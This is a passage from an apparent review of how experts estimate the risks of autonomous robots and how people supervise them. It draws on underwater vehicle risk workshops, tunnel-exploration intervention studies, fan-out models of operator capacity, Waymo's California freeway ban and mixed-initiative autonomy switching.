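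That advice could stop worthwhile missions. For a 5-hour dive, the optimists' estimate of the risk of losing the vehicle is 0.18 and the pessimists' is 0.45. If losing it would cost 1,000,000, the results would have to be worth more than 180,000 to justify the dive on the first estimate, and more than 450,000 on the second. An owner who dislikes risk may still plan with the higher risk estimate, but her dislike of risk doesn't make it the better forecast.

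### Which repairs would work

Another check used the ISE Explorer, a Canadian-built AUV, to see whether experts can tell which faults the engineers will fix successfully. In January 2010, five experts met in Halifax, Canada, and agreed on the probability that each planned repair would work. Brito and Dawson compared these probabilities with what happened on 20 later missions by two identical vehicles.

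The experts were evidently good at ranking the faults by their chance of being fixed. Of the 45 faults in the analysis, five came back, and the experts had given each of those five a chance of 0.5 or less. None of the 30 faults they had given 0.6 or more came back. If the experts' figures had been unrelated to the outcome, all five would have fallen among the 15 lower-rated faults only about once in 400 times.

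The experts' figures are harder to judge as probabilities. Taken literally, they imply that about 13 of the 45 faults would remain unfixed, whereas five came back. But an unfixed fault might not have reappeared during the 20 missions, several of which lasted less than an hour.

Brito and Dawson conclude that the experts tended to underestimate risk because they overlooked how much effort each repair would take. In their statistical model, faults were less likely to return when the repair took more effort. This is plausible, but the model is based on only five recurring faults, and for three of them the team had carried out neither the planned repair nor a different one. An expert can be right that a repair would work and still underestimate the risk if nobody does the repair.

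A good ranking is enough to decide which faults to tackle first, but NOC's director needed more because he had to compare the probability of losing Autosub3 with a limit of 10%.

Brito, Griffiths and colleagues, in *A Behavioral probabilistic risk assessment framework for managing autonomous underwater vehicle deployments*, report a more encouraging result for an Arctic campaign, where predicted and actual risk differed by at most 9%. However, the experts assessed the new data themselves at a second workshop, so the 9% seems to be the difference between an early estimate and a better-informed one, not between an estimate and a count of lost vehicles.

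### Feeling well informed

The Autosub3 risk model gave more weight to answers the experts felt sure about. This improves the estimate only if confident answers are more often right. A recent study of non-experts shows how easily people can come to feel more informed.

For *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) recruited 112 people online and kept the answers of 101. The participants considered whether robots could do 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator door. Before each task they received a different combination of zero to four pieces of information. The four pieces were a success rate for the task, a success rate for a similar task, and a likely way of failing at each. Afterwards they watched a video of a robot succeeding or failing.

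Each piece of information made participants feel better able to assess the robot, and success rates had a larger effect than descriptions of failures. These answers measure how well informed people felt, not whether they predicted what happened in the videos more accurately. The researchers took all the information from real tests, even when they presented it as the robot's own estimate. A wrong success rate might have made people feel just as well informed.

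### When the site or the robot changes

Even a good estimate can go out of date. When NOC planned the Pine Island campaign, the team assumed that the seabed under the glacier was fairly flat, but Autosub3 found a ridge there on mission 431. The team could add that mission's collision to its model, but not the ridge, because the model contained only faults and distances, and the experts had judged those faults for ice shelves in general.

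The list of faults goes out of date too. The Explorer's engineers had identified 54 faults for the first workshop, and 32 new ones had appeared by the second, 18 months later. The original estimate could not have included the new faults individually, however well the experts had judged the first 54.

Experience with one robot is also an uncertain guide to its successor. Brito and Griffiths compare the fault records of Autosub2 and Autosub3:

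| | Autosub2 | Autosub3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance per mission | 9.8 km | 52 km |
| Faults per mission | 0.23 | 1.60 |
| Faults per kilometre | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Share of faults that were mechanical | 2% | 30% |
| Share of faults due to human error | 22% | 10% |

Autosub3 had seven times as many faults per mission as Autosub2, mostly because its missions were longer. Per kilometre, the difference was only about 30%. An engineer who knew Autosub2 could therefore have made a fair guess at how often Autosub3 would go wrong, but would have been less prepared for its mechanical faults, since only one of Autosub2's 50 recorded faults was mechanical. Part of the difference between the vehicles may come from how NOC used them, because many of Autosub3's missions were trials meant to expose weaknesses.

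The same problem arises when a single robot is modified. Autosub3's new rudder actuator seized on its first mission, and Perseverance's new motor settings later caused steering faults on easy ground. After such a change, an assessor has to decide which parts of the robot's old record still apply, and may have no data on the new part.

### Too few people to ask

Judging an unusual robot in an unusual place takes knowledge of both, which few people have. Brito and Dawson describe the number of people who knew the Explorer as "extremely small". The panel therefore included some of the Explorer's most experienced users and developers, who had good reason to want it to succeed. The outside experts NOC used for Autosub3 were more independent, but some of them misread the fault descriptions because they didn't know which backup systems the vehicle carried.

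The nuclear industry is short of qualified people. Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) reported a scarcity of nuclear expertise in both civil and defence work, an ageing workforce, and a "cliff-edge" drop in capability at ONR as people retire. Industry forecasts suggest the two sectors will need about 120,000 workers by the early 2030s, up from 96,000 in 2024. Even fewer people could assess AI-controlled robots, because assessors would also need to know about AI.

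A shortage of experts also makes mistakes harder to find. When eight experts answer, one strange answer stands out and somebody can ask about it. If only one qualified person is available and she misunderstands a fault, her mistake goes into the estimate because there are no other answers to compare hers with.

### Why use a formal procedure at all?

Before formal elicitation was introduced, and often since, the people on the ship decided among themselves whether an AUV should dive. According to Brito and Griffiths, such a group typically includes scientists, engineers and the ship's operator, and often has no statistics on past failures. But it knows the current state of the ice, the weather and the vehicle, and it can decide in an afternoon. It also avoids the false precision of a figure such as 0.55, when another set of experts might have said 0.91.

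But an informal group can have the same biases, and its members are less likely to notice them. If one engineer pictures a beach and another pictures rocks, they may argue about whether the dive is "too risky" without discovering why they disagree. Brito and colleagues found such misunderstandings because the experts had judged each fault separately and written down their reasons. Similarly, anyone can find and correct the error in the Nereid-UI comparison because Brito and Chang published their numbers, but nobody can check a decision this way if the only record of it is a "Go" in the ship's log.

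Organisers of a formal procedure can also test the experts before anyone relies on their judgements. They ask seed questions, whose answers they know but the experts do not, and can then give more weight to the experts whose probabilities prove accurate. The Nereid-UI workshop included ten such questions, but Brito and Chang had not yet analysed the answers when they published their comparison.

The few tests so far are too small to show that formal estimates are accurate. The advantage of formal estimates is that other people can find the mistakes in them. A team at sea can keep much of that advantage without organising a new workshop if it adds new faults to an existing model, as NOC did after the collision under Pine Island Glacier.

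## How well do people supervise a robot that is already acting on its own?

The experts who judged Autosub3's faults had to imagine how each would turn out under ice. A supervisor can watch a fault develop but may have only seconds or minutes to respond.

Suppose the search robot stops in front of a heap of bricks. The supervisor has to notice, which is harder if she is looking at another robot's camera. She has to work out why it stopped, but a robot still calculating a route can look much like one with a jammed track. Then she has to decide whether it will start moving again by itself. If she thinks it won't, she has to give it a useful instruction in time.

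*Attune* (2026), a paper on robot operators' attention, describes two ways of supervising robots remotely. Some operators watch camera feeds continuously for long periods. Others rely on system alerts and step in only when they receive one.

### Four tunnels and one chance to help in each

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested how experience affects these judgements. Its researchers based four simulated tunnels on the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA. Competing teams sent robots into tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces to find objects such as backpacks and mannequins.

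*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* describes an experiment with 27 staff and PhD students from CSIRO and Monash University. The researchers classed 11 as novices, 11 as intermediate and only five as experienced, based on their self-reported backgrounds. All participants watched the same recordings of a tracked robot exploring tunnels. They could intervene once per tunnel, by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The recording then stopped, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next.

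The robot eventually got stuck in three of the four tunnels: in a narrow passage, at a dead end, and near an obstacle after struggling with a slope. In the third tunnel, it kept moving but chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short, unexplored one.

Novices stepped in earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping or coming close to a wall. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Waiting does not always work, but even an experienced participant thought afterwards that the robot might have corrected itself if given more time.

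Most people placed their waypoint close to the robot, whatever their experience. A waypoint also sets the direction the robot should face. The experienced group pointed the robot away from the problem, while the others often misaligned the waypoint and caused detours. In the first tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into the narrow passage because they didn't recognise it as a problem.

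The robot generally explored more ground after an experienced or intermediate participant intervened than it did alone. Novices' interventions made no statistically significant difference, and some reduced the area covered. In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help, and only a few people noticed and corrected its wrong turn.

The differences between the groups are less certain than the published statistics suggest. The analysis treats the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four. Judging from its figures, the robot working alone apparently had only one run per tunnel. Allowing a single intervention also differs from real supervision, where someone who steps in too early can try again. Because each recording stopped at the waypoint, participants didn't see how their decisions turned out and had little chance to learn from them.

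Novices were nevertheless confident in their interventions. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. Choosing supervisors by confidence would have favoured novices over intermediates, even though the intermediates did better.

Almost everyone was willing to help if the robot asked, and most preferred being asked to having to spot the problem themselves. The researchers suggest that mainly novices have this preference, but it did not differ significantly with experience. If the robot can tell when it is in trouble and asks for help, the supervisor doesn't have to notice the problem first.

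### Robot teams with and without an operator

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, used real robots, which face physical dangers that simulated ones don't. They tested them on an outdoor course in Brisbane with rocks, ramps, stairs and narrow gaps. The robots and software came from CSIRO's team, which had tied for the top score in the 2021 final of the Subterranean Challenge.

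Two very experienced operators took part in twelve 30-minute missions, arranged in six pairs. In each mission, three or four robots searched for 16 objects. The operator could intervene in the first mission of a pair but not in the second, which used the same course. He still reviewed the robots' finds in the second mission and submitted them for scoring. The mission records give these results:

| Pair | Objects found when the operator could intervene | Objects found when he could not |
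|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 16 | 13 |
| 3 | 14 | 7 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 15 | 14 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, which apparently includes two objects from the fourth pair that the operator reviewed after time ran out. On either count, most of the operators' advantage comes from the third pair. The other five pairs together had 76 objects with intervention and 72 without.

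In the third pair, an added obstacle left only a narrow gap to part of the course. During the autonomous mission, one robot got through the gap but went no further because the software gave it no task on the other side. This was a good case for human help because the operator could see that a large area remained unexplored, and he believed that a couple of waypoints or a short stretch of teleoperation would have been enough for the robot to reach it.

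*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a similar experience for Team MARBLE, another team in the Subterranean Challenge. The team's supervisor used a robot's camera to drive it through dense fog that its software could not plan a route through. The supervisor then handed control back, and the robot explored several new areas and reported six more objects.

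The operators in Brisbane teleoperated robots for only about two minutes in an average mission. They spent most of their time directing the robots to particular tasks or areas and letting them plan their own movements. The robots covered 17,714 square metres in total with the operators' help, compared with 15,937 without it.

The comparison has some biases. When the operator couldn't intervene, he also couldn't correct the location of an object that a robot had misplaced on the map. In the first pair's supervised mission, one operator scored at least one object through such a correction, which is unrelated to steering robots. A safety observer with an emergency stop followed every robot in both conditions. A team in a collapsed building would have no such observers, so mistakes by the operator or the robots could have worse consequences.

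There were too few safety events to tell whether the operator's ability to intervene made missions safer. Two happened in missions where the operator could intervene and three in the others. In one of the missions with intervention, a robot fell into a ditch despite the operator's presence.

### When intervention does harm

One of the Brisbane operators recalled an earlier run in a cave, where he and a colleague had taken control because they didn't trust the robots' software. Under their control, the robots rolled over and were damaged. He thought the software had since become good enough for operators to trust.

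Operators may also intervene for reasons other than the robot's performance, such as their own mood. One said he had wanted to step in more often on a day when earlier trouble with the robot had put him in a worse mood, but he wasn't sure whether the cause was his mood or the harder course. Both operators rated the missions as more demanding when they were allowed to intervene. One found watching without intervening less stressful, because he didn't have to worry about making bad decisions, but also more frustrating.

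Intervening takes attention from other work. When the operators could control the robots, they took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new find, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not. They then took 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. Robinson and colleagues had not told the operators to hurry, but note that such delays could matter in an urgent mission. The total delay of a minute and three quarters may be important if the find is an injured person.

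An operator who doesn't have to steer can still be late to check a robot's report. In the fourth pair's autonomous mission, a robot detected a rope 31 seconds before the end, but the operator did not look at the report until 43 seconds after it, so the team got no point for the rope.

### Operator errors at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

In June 2015, 23 teams brought robots to Pomona, California, for the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals. The robots, many of them humanoid, had to do disaster-response tasks such as driving a car, opening a door, using a drill and climbing stairs. The operators worked from separate control rooms, and DARPA deliberately degraded their communications with the robots, according to *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017).

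*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own accounts of what went wrong. Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Operators made mistakes because they were hurrying, though none of the robots moved fast enough to fall because of its speed. The paper concludes that operators were the source of the robots' good performance as well as many of their failures. The teams reported on themselves, so they may have missed some errors or blamed the wrong cause, but they had little reason to invent mistakes by their own operators.

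The only link that was always available carried 9,600 bits a second. At that rate, a one-megabyte photograph takes about 14 minutes to arrive (8,000,000 / 9,600 = 833 seconds). An operator who relies on such a link has to choose what to look at and may be making decisions based on an old picture.

Sometimes the link failed where the teams expected it to work. On the second day, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes of the hour allowed for the run, while the robot stood in front of the stairs. Another Carnegie Mellon robot, CHIMP, lost communications during several tasks and crashed the car it was driving, though Atkeson and colleagues point out that it could easily have stopped by itself.

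The first team also wrote software that gave its operators more time. It estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings and froze the robot if it seemed about to push itself over. When this nearly happened during the drilling task, the software stopped the robot and an operator moved it back to a stable position. *NO FALLS, NO RESETS* credits this combination of automatic stops and remote intervention with avoiding catastrophic failures. Like the safe state proposed for the nuclear glovebox, freezing the robot works only if stopping does not make things worse.

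### How many robots can one person supervise?

A supervisor with one fairly reliable robot has little to do for much of the time, so it is tempting to give her more robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to measure how many she can handle, which they called fan-out. It depends on two times, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define as follows:

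- **Neglect time (NT)** is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level.
- **Interaction time (IT)** is how long she needs to attend to it to bring its performance back up.

Together they describe the robot's neglect tolerance. For identical robots that work independently, the greatest number one person can manage is

FO = NT/IT + 1.

Suppose a robot can work unattended for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention. The formula gives 4/1 + 1 = 5 robots per supervisor. The supervisor spends a minute on each robot in turn. When she finishes with the fifth, the first has been alone for 4 minutes and needs attention again.

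How many robots a supervisor can manage depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If she insists on higher standards and can leave each robot alone for only 2 minutes, she can manage three.

Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot in a mixed team can wait while the supervisor attends to the others. If she can leave one robot for only one minute and another needs two minutes of her uninterrupted attention, she can't supervise both, however long the second one can work alone.

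### Clutter, queues and problems nobody notices

The formula gives an upper limit. In the example, the supervisor is busy every second, never has to look for the robot that needs her, and is never needed by two robots at once.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, found that people did not leave robots alone for as long as the robots could run unattended. They first measured neglect time by letting simulated robots run until they reached a goal or got stuck. These times were much longer than those in actual use. Users saw a dead end coming and redirected the robot early, or gave it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with longer ones.

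Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. Before giving an instruction, the supervisor has to check all the robots, choose one, remember what it was doing and work out a solution. The first two steps take longer with ten robots than with two. Olsen and Wood believe giving the command takes up a small part of this time, so a better joystick would not help much.

They then gave each participant 18 simulated robots to search a maze, and counted how many were making progress at any one time. On average, the numbers were:

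| How the robot deals with obstacles | 35% of the maze is obstacles | 22% of the maze is obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a way around those nearby | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Better software let people keep more robots busy, but the best robots were the most sensitive to clutter. A supervisor who had learned to manage nine of them in the easier maze could manage only five in the harder one. Nobody knows beforehand how cluttered an unknown environment will be, so a team size that works in training may be too large for the mission.

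Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a robot spends waiting for help. It may wait because the supervisor is busy with another robot, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. With WT as the waiting time, the formula becomes

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If each robot in the earlier example waits a minute before getting its minute of attention, the limit falls from five robots to three (4/2 + 1).

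Cummings and Mitchell studied people supervising four simulated military drones. Accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted number of drones one person could manage by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from loss of situation awareness, where the operator didn't realise a drone needed attention. More automation reduced this problem, but loss of awareness still lowered the prediction by 36% when the drones handled everything except unusual events. These percentages describe changes in a calculated limit, and the experiment always used four drones.

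They also cite studies in which performance suffered once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the invented example, each robot takes up 20% of the supervisor's time. Three robots keep her busy 60% of the time and four keep her busy 80%, so under a 70% limit she should supervise three. She would then have some time to spare if two robots got into trouble at once.

Recent laboratory robots need much less attention. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long robots practised four handling tasks and how much help they needed. In one task, a robot worked for 2,472 seconds with 21 seconds of human intervention. The paper estimates that ten robots would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. For the least demanding task, the fan-out formula would give more than 100 robots per operator.

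However, the paper warns that these averages don't show how many robots will need help at once. If ten robots on the most demanding task called for help at random moments, about a quarter of the calls would come while the operator was busy with another robot. A robot on a laboratory bench can usually wait, but one slipping down a slope in a tunnel may not be able to, even if it rarely needs help.

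Field teams have chosen to use far fewer robots. Team MARBLE limited its fleet partly because the supervisor would have been less able to help each robot if there were more of them. One of the Brisbane operators thought four robots was the limit for a half-hour mission on that course, and said it was impossible to manage each one closely with four to six.

Real robots also create work that a simulation leaves out. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) describes an operator interface that its developers first tested in simulated caves and with a single real robot. Their way of working did not scale well to more real robots. Cables came loose, sensors failed to start, and the operator's list of tasks grew with every robot.

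### Too much trust and too little

Cummings and Mitchell explain that situation awareness can fall when a supervisor has too much to do, or when she has too little and becomes bored or complacent. The danger of having too little to do grows as robots improve. If a robot has worked well for an hour, the supervisor has good reason to look away, but she then needs longer to understand what is happening when the robot fails.

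A supervisor may not learn that a robot has failed. One Brisbane operator said he had no direct way of knowing when a robot's motor developed a fault. He found out only when he next looked at the robot and saw that it hadn't moved. He wanted the system to alert him.

People are less likely to correct a robot's mistake when the robot keeps moving. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, participants readily noticed when the robot was stuck, but few corrected it when it went back into a tunnel it had already explored. They may have trusted its choice too much, or not remembered where it had been. A clearer map would help someone who had forgotten, but would do less for someone who assumed the robot had a good reason.

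The Brisbane operators, by contrast, seem to have underestimated their robots at first. After watching the autonomous missions, they said the robots were more capable than they had believed, and that they would intervene less in future. One operator expected the robots to run out of time because of the routes they had chosen, but the robots still covered the ground. Both men had already supervised about 100 runs, as the main operator or assisting, but had apparently intervened too often to learn what the robots could do without them.

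Watching robots work alone is therefore useful training, but what an operator learns from it depends on the course. In the sixth pair, the robots found all 16 objects without help, about four minutes sooner than they had with an operator. Someone who concluded from that mission that the robots were best left alone would have done badly in the third pair, where the robots missed more than half the objects. The two courses differed by a few obstacles and a narrow gap, and the operators hadn't been allowed to walk through either beforehand.

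## When is reduced autonomy the better choice?

An assessor who doubts a robot can reduce its autonomy rather than cancel its mission or have someone watch it throughout. This works best if she can identify the kinds of places or actions in which the robot is likely to fail, because she can then restrict it only there. If she knows only that it sometimes fails, she has to restrict it for the whole mission and accept the drawbacks throughout.

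### Six ways to restrict a robot

| Restriction | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower speed | Obstacles the robot or supervisor notices late, and hard impacts | A longer mission |
| Smaller permitted area | Places where the robot has failed or nobody has tested it | Work outside the area |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Mistakes that nobody can undo | Waiting, and a working link |
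| Tether | Loss of contact, and sometimes loss of the robot | Range, and a cable that can snag |
| Automatic return when the link fails | A robot stranded out of reach | An unfinished task |
| A person takes over one function | A particular weakness of the robot | The person's time, and handovers |

If a robot starts to brake two seconds after an obstacle comes into view, it travels 2 metres in that time at 1 metre per second, but only half a metre at 0.25 metres per second. A collision at the lower speed has one sixteenth of the energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

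*Intelligent Robots for Use in Hazardous DOE Environments*, by Bruemmer, Marble and colleagues, shows why a teleoperated robot's response to a lost communication link matters. It describes a robot used in July 2001 to survey radiation in three rooms of a contaminated waste treatment building in Idaho. While the operators were training in a mock-up, the link failed just after they had told the robot to accelerate. The robot kept accelerating and drove through the walls of a neighbouring test area. The engineers then added a "watchdog" that halted the robot when it lost contact.

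In the real building, the robot drove out of range and the watchdog stopped it after several seconds. The robot could not turn round or look for a signal, so someone had to move an antenna further into the doorway. If people had been unable to enter, the robot would have stayed there for good. Automatic return would have solved this, but it only works if the robot can find its own way back. A robot therefore sometimes needs more autonomous skill to make a restriction safe.

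The last restriction in the table can be very narrow. At Sellafield, an operator moved Spot's arm while Spot kept its own balance. Bruemmer and colleagues describe an operator taking over the steering to push a box out of the way, while the robot can still refuse a command if the box resists too strongly. To take a sample, the robot has to touch the surface, so the operator might switch off the usual obstacle avoidance but leave the bump sensors active as a last resort.

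### Waymo loses the freeways but keeps the streets

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A video also showed a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The DMV found that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides in other states too.

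The cars continued to drive on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) also reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. That figure is consistent with the DMV's decision because it averages over all kinds of driving, and a car with an excellent average can still be dangerous at a freeway closure.

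The ban covers whole freeways, although most of a freeway is not under construction. An order to avoid only closures would fail whenever the car didn't recognise one, but the car can obey an order to stay off freeways because they are all on its map. An assessor who shrinks a robot's permitted area has to choose a boundary the robot can recognise reliably, even if this rules out a lot of harmless ground. City streets have roadworks too, but cars drive more slowly there, so the same mistake would probably do less harm.

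Waymo gave freeway rides to employees and their guests for more than a year before opening them to the public in November 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. In May 2026 it paused the rides because several cars had driven into sections closed for construction. It began to resume them on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Just over three months later, cars drove into a closure again. Waymo presumably had plenty of evidence that its cars could drive on freeways, but to lift the restriction safely, it needed evidence about how they handled closures.

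### Letting the person choose who drives

A restriction on autonomy can also last for only part of a task. A group led by Manolis Chiou at the University of Birmingham tested whether people can tell when to drive a robot themselves and when to leave it to the software. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016), 24 people steered a simulated wheeled robot through a maze of 11 by 13.5 metres and back, and the researchers had usable data from 23 of them.

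Each participant made the trip in three ways. In teleoperation, they steered the robot with a joystick. In the autonomous mode, they clicked a destination and the robot planned its own route and avoided obstacles. In the third mode, they could switch between the two at any time by pressing a button.

The researchers impaired the robot's driving and the participant's driving in turn. In one part of the maze, they added noise to the robot's laser readings, so it had trouble locating itself and avoiding obstacles. In another part, they handed the participant ten cards with pairs of 3D shapes and asked whether the shapes in each pair were identical. They told participants to prioritize the cards over driving. Each difficulty occurred once on the way out and once on the way back.

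| | Average time | Average collisions | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation only | 429.6 s | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| Autonomous navigation only | 483.9 s | 0.61 | 35.2 |
| Person can switch | 413.6 s | 0.57 | 41.4 |

The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and a higher score means the task felt harder. Switching was only 16 seconds faster than teleoperation, but it cut collisions by about three quarters. Most collisions under teleoperation happened while participants were trying to drive and answer the cards at the same time. With switching, they could let the software drive during the cards and take over where the laser was noisy.

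However, the design of the maze favoured switching. The noise and the cards never occurred at the same time, so either the robot or the operator was always unimpaired. In a collapsed building, dust might blind the laser just as the team leader asks the operator for a report. Participants had also practised with both difficulties, and had to finish a training course without a collision before they could begin.

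People also switched between autonomy and joystick control when they did not need to. Chiou (2017), in *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation*, describes one participant who switched 37 times in a single run. He briefly took the joystick whenever he felt the robot was driving badly, for instance around sharp corners.

### Letting the software switch as well

Somebody who is overloaded may be too busy to press the button. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, therefore added software that could also change who was driving. Roboticists call this mixed initiative. The software compares the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an ideal planner would choose if the map were complete. It then smooths the shortfall over time:

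new error = 0.06 × latest shortfall + 0.94 × old error

If a robot that was driving perfectly suddenly stops, the shortfall jumps to 0.1 metres per second, the highest value the software uses. The error then takes 20 updates to pass 0.07, so a very short pause has no effect. The first version of the software switched drivers whenever the error passed 0.07, which happened far too often. The final version used graded rules instead of a single threshold. It also did not switch drivers while the robot was reversing, since whoever was in control was probably backing out of trouble.

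The group tested this version in the old maze with 16 of the earlier participants, and then with 12 people and a real robot in a university building. In the second test, which imitated a search for victims, participants drove the robot to three places, looked for hazard signs and stuffed animals (a meerkat was a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one), and marked them on a floor plan. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and the wireless signal was weak in one office.

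| Who could switch | Simulated maze | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (teleoperation only) | – | 366.3 s |
| Only the person | 418.5 s | 327.9 s |
| Only the software | 392.3 s | – |
| Either | 374.2 s | 349.5 s |

In the maze, mixed initiative was 44 seconds faster than leaving the choice to the person. Some of the improvement may be practice, because the 418.5 seconds recorded when the person chose came from a visit seven months earlier, when the same participants drove the same maze. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, and none for four of the 16 people. It may have helped in another way, by letting participants who trusted it to take over concentrate on the cards.

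With the real robot, the order reversed. People did best when only they could switch, and only this arrangement was significantly faster than teleoperation. It took 327.9 seconds, compared with 349.5 when the software could also switch. That difference could be chance, but the researchers saw a problem when both could switch. A participant would drive up to a hazard sign to read it. The software's only goal was to get the robot to the middle of the room, so it registered poor progress and took over. The participant then took control back. Chiou and colleagues call this a "conflict for control".

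The number of switches fits this account. There were about 9 per run when only the person could switch and 15 when either the person or the software could. The software made 3.4 of those 15. If participants reversed nearly all of the software's switches, that would explain the six extra. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer, but it may have switched more for people who were already doing badly.

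Later switchers used more information about the operator. *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control* (Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that used an ordinary webcam to estimate whether the operator was paying attention to the robot, and reports that it helped with both performance and workload. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos and Petousakis, 2022) compares Chiou's switcher, in a simulated disaster, with one that also estimated where the operator wanted to go. The new switcher led to fewer collisions and less conflict over control, which supports the explanation that the old one had misread what operators were trying to do.

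People can also influence a robot's path while it drives itself, instead of switching between direct and automatic control. Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing but Not Caring*, tested this in two studies with 20 people each. It was as efficient as switching but did not significantly reduce workload. The gains from variable autonomy seem to depend more on good timing and a correct guess about the person's aim than on exactly how control is shared.

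### A robot that learns where it needs help

Chiou's switcher reacts after the robot's progress has already dropped. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, propose a robot that plans its requests for help in advance. It has four levels of autonomy:

- **No autonomy:** a person performs the action.
- **Verified autonomy:** the robot asks first and acts only if the person approves.
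- **Supervised autonomy:** the robot acts while a person watches and can override it.
- **Unsupervised autonomy:** the robot acts with nobody involved.

The robot chooses a level for each action separately, so it may cross an empty car park alone but ask before it opens a door. It works as follows:

1. It looks up which levels people have allowed for this action in this situation.
2. For each of those levels, it predicts the person's response from past responses. At the verified level she can approve or refuse, and at the supervised level she can override or do nothing.
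3. It adds the cost of the action to the cost of the person's help, and chooses the actions and levels with the lowest expected total for the whole trip.
4. It acts, and records what the person did.
5. It updates its predictions. From time to time it considers a neighbouring level that looks cheaper. If that level is not yet allowed, it has to ask a person for permission to try it.

The level of autonomy affects the likely outcome as well as the time and effort required. Suppose the robot opens 90% of the doors it tries, and the person approves 80% of its requests. At the verified level, the robot gets through on a given attempt with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. At the supervised level, if the person overrides the robot 20% of the time and always opens the door herself when she does, the probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92.

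Basich and colleagues tested the method in simulation. A delivery robot had to cross roads and pass through coloured doors on a campus, and had no information about what the colours meant. On a route that it repeated, the share of its actions at each level changed like this:

| | At the start | Trip 25 | Trip 100 | Trip 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person acts | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Robot asks first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
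| Person watches | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Robot acts alone | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

The robot needed about 275 responses from the person to reach this point. It stopped using the two middle levels because either acting alone or giving the action to the person carried lower penalties in this task.

A second simulation shows that approval protects against an irreversible action only if the robot asks while it can still safely wait. A self-driving car finds its lane blocked and has to use the oncoming lane to get past. Before it pulls out, it may ask for approval, because it can safely wait for the answer. Once it is in the oncoming lane, waiting is dangerous, and another car may have filled the space behind it. From then on, a person has to watch and be ready to take over.

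### Two doors and two levels

An invented example with two levels shows how the costs decide. A robot can either ask before it opens a door or open it while a person watches. All costs are in seconds of the person's time:

- A request takes 4 seconds. If she refuses, she opens the door herself, which takes another 10.
- Watching takes 1 second. If she has to override the robot, she needs another 20 to sort out the situation.

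Let q be the probability that she objects to the robot opening a particular kind of door. Assume for now that she objects equally often at both levels. The expected costs are

asking: 4 + 10q

being watched: 1 + 20q

The two are equal at q = 0.3. The robot should open the door under supervision when q is lower and ask when q is higher.

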